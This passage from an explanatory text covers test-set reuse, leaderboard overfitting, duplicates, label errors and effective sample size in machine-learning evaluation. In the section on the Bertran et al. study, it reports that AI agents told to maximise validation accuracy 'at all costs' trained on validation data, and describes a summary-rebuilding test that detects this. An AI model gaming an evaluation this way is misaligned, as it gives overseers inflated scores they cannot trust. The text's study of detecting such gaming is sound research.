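Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard has an easier job. It doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their procedure, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The host chooses a step size, such as 1 point.
2. A participant submits a model, and the host measures its test error.
3. If the error is lower than the best published error by more than the step, the host publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step.
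4. Otherwise the host repeats the old best score.

An error rate can fall by a full percentage point at most about 100 times, so a participant can see only a limited number of different histories of published scores, even after submitting many models. A union bound over those histories shows that the error of the published best score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submitted models and n is the size of the test set. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, many more submissions raise this bound only slightly.

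This guarantee is also loose. With the best choice of step, it ensures only that the published best score is within about 16 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples, and within about 3.5 points on a million examples. But a thousand times as many submissions would widen these margins only to about 19 and 4.1 points.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the Ladder's fixed step with a rule that a new model must beat the old best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. When they simulated a participant combining random guesses on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed about as large as expected from chance alone. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.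 This mainly shows that the rule does no harm, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much this had inflated the scores. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 (named CIFAR-10.1) and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

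Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning on the old test images;
- the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are systematically harder;
- the sampling gap, which is the luck of the draw in the new test set.

The sampling gap is at most about 1 point on 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drop. Comparing older and newer models helps separate the other two explanations. Newer models have had more tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost more accuracy if tuning had caused the drop, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

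Recht and colleagues also found evidence that image difficulty was responsible for the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet test set. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the intended object. When the new set included only the images that the most workers had accepted, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set, instead of 11.8 points lower.

The version with the 11.8-point drop was meant to match the original images in how often workers accepted them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some doubtful images got a high acceptance rate by luck and were included. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

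Some of those 3.6 points might still come from reuse. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison of old and new models wouldn't detect.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Kaggle splits each competition's test examples into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If the split is random, the private part is a fresh test set from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compares public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

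The study found little overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was positive about as often as negative. The five exceptions had other problems. The organisers of one hadn't split the data randomly, three had very small test sets, and one had 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting. In most of the competitions they examined in detail, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. The effect was usually under 1 point. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse, but say a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

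In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues list similar findings for MNIST, the question-answering benchmark SQuAD and the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. They warn that nearly all of these studies concern classification and that regression benchmarks may suffer more. A few large errors can dominate a squared-error score, which gives participants more chance variation to exploit.

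### Why has reuse done so little harm?

A large test set only partly explains why scores hold up after heavy reuse. The most popular competition in the Kaggle study had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. If the labels were coin flips, combining that many random guesses would inflate a score by about 8 points. The competition's actual public and private scores were almost equal, even among the best submissions.

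Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, since they ignore most of the information in the scores if they change course only when a new model clearly beats the old best. Recht and colleagues add that ordinary training methods produce only a small range of models, which leaves few chances to find one that suits the test set by luck. A test set also lasts longer when the models tested on it are similar, and Mania and colleagues point out that models have become more alike as they have improved. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

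Testing them requires changing what researchers can see or remember, which is impractical with a whole field but easy with AI agents. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on the language model Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census records. An agent proposed a model, trained it, saw its validation score and tried again, up to several hundred times.

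In one experiment, one agent developed a model and another summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, with no access to the validation data or the first agent's code, then had to rebuild the model from the summary. For 38 of 41 models, the rebuilt version came within 5% of the original score or beat it. Without a summary, agents only matched the first agent's first attempt. In a language-modelling example, performance held up with a 16-token summary but collapsed with 8 tokens. Summaries this short can't hold the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the strategies can't have depended on them much.

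The summaries barely improve the formal guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all possible 32-token messages gives a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues expect that giving more weight to sensible messages would make the margin much smaller, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this.

In the other experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, not its score. On all eight tasks, they did as well as or slightly better than agents given full scores. The guarantee is useful here. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the seventh improvement can follow any of about 14 million feedback histories. For 5,000 examples, the 95% half-width is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A tighter bound for classification gives half-widths of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and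 the observed gaps between validation and fresh data were 0.0 to 1.9 points. With a million examples, the looser formula gives half-widths of 0.17 to 0.33 points.

These results support the idea that useful strategies are simple and that researchers need little detail from the scores. But the agents' background knowledge comes partly from papers by researchers who tuned on the same public benchmarks, so a short summary may draw on years of earlier reuse. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may also have memorised some validation examples. They consider this unlikely to explain the results, because the agents improved gradually, but say that only newly collected data would settle the question.

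The same agents could also overfit. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", gave them direct access to the validation examples, and on several tasks used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Many agents had trained on the validation examples, which is a cruder fault than adapting to scores. When fresh agents tried to rebuild these models from 128-token summaries, they failed at all 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the 64 others, so this rebuilding test detects this kind of cheating but raises some false alarms.

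### When there are several ways to be best

The email provider may care about missed spam, lost legitimate mail and speed. A leaderboard that combines these into one score changes only when a submission sets a new record. If users can choose how to weight the three criteria, a filter can set a record under one weighting and be mediocre under the rest. Many more submissions then set records, and each one reveals something about the test set.

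Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this can undo the Ladder's advantage. For any fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows like log k. When the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, it grows like √k, as in the worst case for adaptive reuse. Publishing only the name of a roughly best model, without scores, does not avoid the √k requirement.

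Another experiment simulated participants who deliberately exploit the feedback on four collections of language-model tests. When submissions were judged by a single score, participants saw a score only if it set a new record. When there were several criteria, they saw a submission's results unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final entry that ranks first on the reused test examples but not on held-out ones.

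| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, several criteria | Score gap, single score | Score gap, several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 | 11.9 |

Each gap is the difference between the published best score and the true one, at the 90th percentile of 250 trials. Participants made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others.

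Even a single score was unsafe on three of the four benchmarks, because any new record, however small, changed the leaderboard. Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, helps. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria. Larger minimums reduced these shares further but also hid real improvements.

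Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers, who aren't trying to exploit a leaderboard, run into the problem. But their result means the reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, where one score decided the ranking, may not carry over to benchmarks that report many scores.

### Agents that improve themselves

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools or code, and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called REUSE for deciding which changes to keep. In each round, an agent proposes up to K changes, and REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on the same n evaluation tasks, using an exact one-sided McNemar's test. The agent learns only which change REUSE accepted, if any.

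REUSE then divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round. After p accepted changes, there are

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$$

possible histories before round t, and in each of them the agent's next proposals don't depend on the evaluation tasks in any other way. If the procedure controls the error over all of these histories, then with 95% confidence every accepted change is a real improvement.

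But the test for accepting a change becomes stricter as the search goes on. In round 100, with eight proposals per round and three changes already accepted, the allowance for one comparison is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the old and new systems differ in outcome on 5% of tasks, a change must improve the success rate by about 1.9 points to have a good chance of passing on 10,000 tasks. With a million tasks, about 0.19 points is enough.

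Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 30 runs of an agent that adjusted a classifier of forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with eight proposed changes per round, and they checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The simpler rules they compared with REUSE included keeping the best of the eight proposals if it scored higher than the current classifier, applying an ordinary 5% significance test, and dividing the 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons in a run.

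| Rule | False improvements accepted, n = 2,000 | Final gain, n = 2,000 | False improvements accepted, n = 10,000 | Final gain, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of eight | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 points |
| Ordinary 5% test | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

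The rule that accepted dozens of false improvements produced a final system as good as REUSE did, because most of those false improvements did little damage. The final system's score on the reused tasks overstated its true gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 tasks and 0.15 with 10,000. As in the Kaggle competitions, reuse had a small effect when nobody was trying to exploit it.

On 2,000 tasks, REUSE did much better than an equal division of the allowance, probably because it uses more of the allowance early, when large improvements are easiest to find. The experiment doesn't show that the correction for adaptive reuse was necessary, because the equal division, which ignores adaptivity, also accepted no false improvements. The correction matters more when a single bad change would do serious harm, or when the agent has a reason to exploit the benchmark.

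## When is a large test set less informative than its size suggests?

An email provider with 10 million labelled messages can easily set aside 100,000 to test a mail filter. By the standard-error formula, a test set of that size measures a 10% error rate to within 0.19 percentage points. The formula covers only chance error, which comes from which messages happened to end up in the test set, and it assumes that they are independent draws from the mail the filter will process. Systematic error, or bias, comes from the way people collected, divided and labelled the messages, and adding more messages of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

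If the bias is b, the typical distance between the measured and the true error rate is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a flaw in the test set raises a measured error rate of 10% by 0.5 points. With 1,000 messages, the chance error is 0.95 points and the measured rate is typically 1.07 points from the true one. With a million messages, the chance error falls to 0.03 points, but the typical distance is still 0.50 points, and the 95% confidence interval is ±0.06 points around the wrong value.

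A test set's effective sample size is the number of independent, representative examples that would be equally informative. If the error rate is 10% and the test set's estimate of it is biased by 0.5 percentage points, the effective sample size can't exceed 3,600, because an estimate from 3,600 independent, representative examples has a standard error of 0.5 points. Even without bias, the effective sample size can be far smaller than the actual number of examples when they resemble one another.

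### Many messages from the same user

If a filter handles one user's mail badly, it will probably make mistakes on many of that user's messages. Suppose a test set has c messages from each user. Score each message 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so that a score has variance σ² = e(1 − e), and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same user. The sum of one user's scores has c variances and c(c − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

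$$c\sigma^2 + c(c-1)\rho\sigma^2 = c\sigma^2\,[1+(c-1)\rho].$$

Different users are independent, so the variances of all n/c users add up. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured error rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(c-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

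At 10% error, ρ = 0.05 means that error rates for individual users vary around 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. A million messages from 1,000 users have a design effect of 50.95, so they are only as informative as about 19,600 independent messages. The half-width of the confidence interval is 0.42 points, instead of 0.06 for a million independent messages. Ten million messages from the same users would be equivalent to only about 19,960. The effective size can never exceed the number of users divided by ρ, here 20,000, so a much more precise estimate requires more users. Labelling just 20 messages from each user gives an effective size of about 10,300, more than half that of the million messages, with 2% of the labelling.

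When groups differ in size, Anglin suggests the average size as a reasonable approximation for c. This approximation can fail badly if a few users send a large share of the messages. Suppose ten of the 1,000 users send half of the million messages. The average is still 1,000 per user, but the variance depends on the sum of the squared group sizes, so the effective size drops from 19,600 to about 790.

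Clustered standard errors handle unequal groups and don't require an estimate of ρ. For each user, the developers subtract the expected number of mistakes (ê times the user's number of messages) from the actual number and square the result. They sum the squares, take the square root of the sum and divide by n. For a paired comparison, they do the same with scores of +1, −1 and 0 in place of mistakes.

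The method needs many groups, and Anglin simulated what happens with few. The simulated classifier is right on 90% of texts on average, with person-to-person differences that give a ρ of about 0.1. The test sets contain 5 to 50 people with about 3 or 30 texts each. With 3 texts per person, nominal 95% intervals from a bootstrap that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 92% of the time. With 20 people and 30 texts each, replacing n with the effective size raised coverage to 93.0%, and a further correction for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%. The formulas give those 600 texts an effective size of about 154, or 135 after the second correction.

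A bootstrap can also account for the groups. The clustered bootstrap resamples people, keeping each person's texts together, and the hierarchical bootstrap then resamples texts within each person. In the same setting, with imaginary examples added to stabilize both methods, coverage was 91.7% for the clustered bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. With only about 3 texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were somewhat too wide.

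Baygin and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units when the claim is about new people. That count is correct when ρ is 1, meaning the model gets either all or none of each person's segments right. At ρ = 0.05, the segments would be equivalent to about 310 independent ones. The rule is safe when nobody has estimated ρ, but it can discard most of the information. Guyon and colleagues overcounted when they suggested that 100 characters from each of 100 writers would supply 10,000 independent characters. Even at ρ = 0.01, those characters would be equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones.

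### Rare cases

Suppose one message in 10,000 is phishing. A 1% test set drawn from 10 million messages contains about 10 phishing messages. If the filter catches 8, its measured recall is 80%, with a half-width of about 25 points by the ordinary formula and a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. The other 99,990 messages don't make this estimate more precise, because recall is calculated only from the phishing messages. The problem doesn't show up in the overall error rate, since a filter that never flags phishing is wrong on only 0.01% of messages.

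According to Anglin's tables, estimating a recall of 80% with a 95% interval of ±10 points takes 61 positive examples, ±5 points takes 245 and ±2.5 points takes 983. If one message in 10,000 is phishing, a random test set would need about 2.45 million messages to contain 245 phishing messages.

Stratified sampling, which draws the held-out share separately from each class, guarantees 10 phishing messages instead of the 4 to 17 that a random draw would usually produce, but it doesn't raise the average number. To get more, the provider needs an enriched test set, which has a larger share of the rare class. It could hold out 245 of its 1,000 phishing messages along with 10,000 ordinary ones, but this leaves fewer phishing messages for training. If the filter learns to recognise phishing mainly from those examples, losing a quarter of them raises the reducible part of its error on phishing by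 about 9% on a learning curve with β = 0.3.

Precision and overall error measured on an enriched test set need correction because they depend on how common each class is, while recall involves only one class and needs none. Suppose the filter flags 196 of the 245 phishing messages and 20 of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Precision on the test set is 196/216, or 91%. But each phishing message in the test set represents about 4 in the full data, and each ordinary message about 1,000. Weighting the counts gives 800 correct flags and 20,000 false ones, so precision on the full data is about 4%.

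The weighted figure depends mostly on those 20 false alarms, so its relative standard error is about 22%. If the filter had raised no false alarms on the 10,000 ordinary messages, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.03% on the false-alarm rate. That is 3,000 false alarms in the full data, and the precision could be as low as 21%. An easier way to measure precision is to run the filter on new mail and label a few hundred of the messages it flags.

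The same arithmetic applies to any subgroup. ImageNet's 50 validation images per class measure an accuracy of 80% on one class only to within about 11 points, although the whole set of 50,000 measures overall accuracy to within a fraction of a point.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Large collections often contain the same item several times, and a random split scatters the copies. If a share s of the test examples have a copy in the training set, and the model's error is e₁ on those and e₂ on the rest, the measured error is too low by

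$$s\,(e_2 - e_1),$$

whatever the size of the test set. A small held-out fraction makes this worse. If a message has one copy elsewhere in the data, a random split that holds out a third puts the copy in the training set 67% of the time, and a split that holds out 1% does so 99% of the time.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for duplicates in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained a network, used it to find each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set. Most duplicates were the same photograph with different colours or cropping. A ResNet-110 network had an error of 26.1% on the full CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% on the duplicates.

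Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. Across six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Only two networks swapped ranks, and they had been 0.01 points apart. The new images seem to have been harder than average, so these increases overstate the effect of the duplicates. Deleting the 286 duplicates from CIFAR-10 would have raised ResNet-110's error by about 0.15 points, while replacing them raised it by 0.51. On CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicates would have raised its error by about 2.3 points, while replacing them raised it by 3.2.

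In web text, many duplicates are automatically generated pages that differ only in a name or a date. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a large web collection, and 61 times in its validation part. The paper measures the effect of duplicates with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model trained on LM1B, a collection of news sentences, had a perplexity of 21.8 on the official validation set, but 10.1 on validation examples with a near-copy in training and 23.6 on those without.

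Recent audits have found higher rates of duplication. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to compare document classifiers, and *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined public collections of brain scans.

| Held-out data | Share with a copy or near-copy in training | Source |
|---|---|---|
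| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles) | 0.7% | Lee and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | Barz and Denzler |
| C4 | 4.6% | Lee and colleagues |
| LM1B | 4.9% | Lee and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9% | Barz and Denzler |
| RealNews (news articles) | 14.4% | Lee and colleagues |
| Most widely used brain-tumour collection | 28.8% | Vangala and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP | 35.2% | Larson and Leach |

Supposedly separate datasets can also contain the same examples. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) reports that Spica, a training set for models that grade image captions, contains 68.4% of the test samples in another dataset, Polaris. For 96.7% of the shared image-caption pairs, the average human rating was also identical.

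Many duplicates don't always lower the measured error much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed the results of a large image model. When Vangala and colleagues removed all 460 leaked images from the brain-tumour test set, the average accuracy of nine kinds of network fell by only about 0.9 points. The drop may be small partly because accuracies above 98% are routine on this task, and when e₂ is only a few per cent, s(e₂ − e₁) can't be large.

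The usual remedy is to find the copies and keep all of them on one side of the split. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) groups near-duplicates in chains, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one group. It then keeps one member of each group. Lee and colleagues instead delete the copies from training, which leaves the test set intact. The matching rule needs checking on clean data, because a common image-matching method wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where Vangala and colleagues found no duplicates.

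For some uses, removing every copy would make the test too hard. A spam campaign that ran last week may still be running next week, and a filter should recognise it. Training on earlier mail and testing on later mail keeps the repetitions that the filter will encounter in use.

### Test data unlike the data in use

Suppose the provider can't read its users' mail and tests the filter on messages that users volunteered. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for the error of such a sample. If a share f of all messages is in the sample,

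$$\hat{e} - e = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sqrt{e(1-e)},$$

where r is the correlation, over all messages, between being in the sample and being one that the filter gets wrong. A random draw keeps r at around 1/√N, which is 0.0001 for 100 million messages. Nothing keeps it that small when users choose what to send.

Suppose users volunteer a million of 100 million messages, and r is 0.005. That correlation sounds negligible. It means that the sample includes 1.15% of the messages the filter gets wrong and 0.98% of those it gets right. A true error of 10% then measures as 11.5%. Setting the squared error of the biased sample equal to the variance of a random one gives the effective sample size,

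$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,r^2},$$

which is about 400 here.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the late polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses were only as informative as about 400 random ones, and the margin of error was about 5 points instead of the 0.06 for a random sample of that size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

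For a fixed r, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a 2024 election survey. The survey's estimate of Trump's share was off by no more than two standard errors in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but by more than ten in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

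The provider can't estimate r from the volunteered messages, because they contain no information about the messages that users kept. It would need a random sample of current mail, perhaps from users who agree to let staff check whatever the provider draws. By the formula, 1,000 such messages would measure the error rate better than the million volunteered ones. Weighting works well for an enriched test set because the provider knows exactly how likely it was to draw each message. For volunteered data, it has to estimate how likely each message was to be included, and Meng warns that one badly estimated small probability can give a single example an enormous weight.

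The identity describes one average at one time, and a biased sample can still be useful for other purposes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of a large COVID-19 survey, concedes that the survey systematically overestimated US vaccination rates, but argues that the survey was meant to detect trends, such as local rises in symptoms, which a stable bias would not hide. Similarly, if volunteered messages are about equally hard for two filters, the bias mostly cancels when developers compare them. This may be why every model was less accurate on the new ImageNet test set but their order hardly changed.

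Sometimes the data are unrepresentative because of how developers divided them. Anglin advises putting all of a person's texts on the same side of the split if the model will be used on new people, since a model can learn individual habits of speech. If it will only classify texts from people already in the data, those habits are legitimate information and a random split is fine. In the brain-tumour collection, 3,064 of the images came from 233 patients, and 95.5% of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace came from patients who also had images in the training set. Deleting duplicate images doesn't remove this overlap, because neighbouring slices of one tumour are different images.

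A model may also learn where an example came from. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier using only properties of the image files, such as dimensions and compression settings. It separated tumour from no-tumour cases with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, because the collection's compilers had merged sources with different mixes of diagnoses. RVL-CDIP comes entirely from the archives of tobacco lawsuits, and most pages carry identification codes. Larson and Leach could classify 69% of the documents using only features of these codes. On documents from other sources, classifiers that used only the image lost up to 28 points, while those that read the text lost 3 to 4.

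Holding out whole hospitals, companies or archives measures this loss, but the design effect then applies again. For a claim about new hospitals, a test on three hospitals has only three independent units, however many patients they treated.

Developers who test on the most recent period may need to leave a gap between the training and test data. If the task is to predict whether a customer will leave within 30 days, for example, they have to drop the last 30 days of training examples, because their labels depend on events in the test period.

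### Wrong labels

Suppose a share w of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with them. The filter appears wrong when it makes a mistake on a correctly labelled message and when it is right on a mislabelled one, so its measured error is

$$e(1-w) + (1-e)w = e + w(1-2e).$$

With 3.3% wrong labels, a filter with a true error of 2% has a measured error of about 5.2%. The measured gap between two filters shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2w, where w is the fraction of wrong labels, so detecting it takes about 15% more examples. This part of the problem is chance error, so a larger test set can make up for it.

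The 3.3% comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and, for most of them, had five paid workers check each flagged example. Workers confirmed about half of the flags. The 3.3% average is a lower limit because nobody checked the unflagged examples. Label error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. The rate for the ImageNet validation set was about 6%.

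Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with trained annotators. They found that roughly 12% of the original labels were wrong, about twice as many as previously found. A third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show no object from any of them.

Real label errors are correlated with models' mistakes, because a model trained on labels from the same source can learn to repeat the labellers' errors. RVL-CDIP is an extreme case. Larson and Leach found wrong labels on about 10.5% of its documents, but the best reported model disagrees with the labels on only 1.2%. If the test set has the same rate of wrong labels, that model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of them. Duplicates probably help it do so, since a training copy of a test document may carry the same wrong label.

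Bias of this kind can favour one sort of model over another. When Volkov and colleagues switched to the new labels, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05 points. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1, and the gap fell from 18.8 points to 13.7. Chance can't explain a change that large on 48,000 images. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, which accepts any of the correct labels on an image with several objects.

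Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6 points.

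Correcting labels has already changed rankings on benchmarks where the labels are worse. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark and 62.8% in another, both of which test how well AI systems turn questions into database queries. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 questions, one of 16 systems went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Before the corrections, the sample ranked the systems much as all 1,534 questions did (rank correlation 0.85), but the ranking after the corrections was only weakly related to the one before (0.32). Some of the changes in rank could still be luck, because the sample had only 100 questions.

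Selecting hard examples for a test set raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 6% of labels are wrong, and a benchmark's designers keep only the images that a 90%-accurate model got wrong. The model fails on nearly all the mislabelled images but on only a tenth of the others, so about 39% of the benchmark will have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in a benchmark built from model failures, where about half of the best model's errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

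Relabelling every message is expensive, but rechecking only some of them can introduce a new bias. If the provider's staff recheck only the messages marked as the filter's mistakes, they will remove the label errors that count against the filter and leave those that count in its favour. Rechecking a random sample avoids this. To compare two spam filters, staff need to recheck only the messages on which the filters disagree, as when they label new mail.

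## How are models trained on web text tested?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer. Developers can therefore easily hold out hundreds of millions of tokens without labeling anything. But people use finished models for other tasks, such as solving physics problems or repairing software. To test these abilities, someone has to write the problems and decide how to grade the answers. These tests often have only a few hundred to a few thousand questions.

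### Held-out text

The score on held-out text is the log loss per token,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid \text{the tokens before } w_t),$$

where T is the number of held-out tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

In their 2020 study of how loss falls with scale, Kaplan and colleagues reserved about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens, or 2.9%, as a test set. The Pile's validation and test sets each contain 0.1% of the collection, or roughly 330 million tokens at about four characters per token. In 2026, Qin and colleagues used 5 million held-out documents from Dolma-3, a large collection of training text. If those documents average 1,000 tokens, the held-out set has about 5 billion tokens, more than 150 times as many as their smallest training runs used.

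Developers use held-out loss to choose settings. At each of two model sizes, Qin and colleagues considered four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and kept the combination with the lowest held-out loss. They also used it to fit a scaling law,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{d^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{m^{\beta}},$$

for a model with d parameters trained on m tokens. Developers fit the constants on small models and use the formula to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. Li and colleagues found that most scaling studies fit training or validation loss, though only 29 of the 51 papers in their survey described how they evaluated their models.

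The precision of a held-out loss depends on the number of documents more than the number of tokens, because a text that is hard to predict tends to be hard throughout. For example, a test set might contain 5 billion tokens in 5 million documents, with a standard deviation of 3 for the losses on single tokens and 0.5 for the average losses of whole documents. Treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.00004, while treating only the documents as independent gives 0.0002, about five times as much.

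Both figures are tiny compared with the other uncertainties, such as the standard deviation of 0.0082 between random seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Under the same assumptions, about 3,700 documents would bring the standard error down to 0.0082. If the best of 20 settings were picked on 5 million documents, luck would lower the winner's measured loss by at most about 0.0004. The scaling law is much less certain, since the 95% interval for Qin and colleagues' floor E runs from 1.0 to 1.6.

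Very long documents reduce the effective sample size. If a tenth of a 300-million-token held-out set is in books of 100,000 tokens and the rest is in pages of 1,000, its 270,300 documents give only about the same precision as 27,500 documents of equal length. The standard error in that case is 0.003, still less than half the variation between seeds.

A 0.1% hold-out can still be too small to measure one part of the collection. A source that contributes 20,000 documents has about 20 of them in the hold-out, which gives a standard error of 0.11. Near-copies of training text in the hold-out can also lower the loss. Qin and colleagues report that improvements in held-out loss carried over to benchmarks, but a developer can't tell from the loss alone which tasks a model can do.

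### What a question costs

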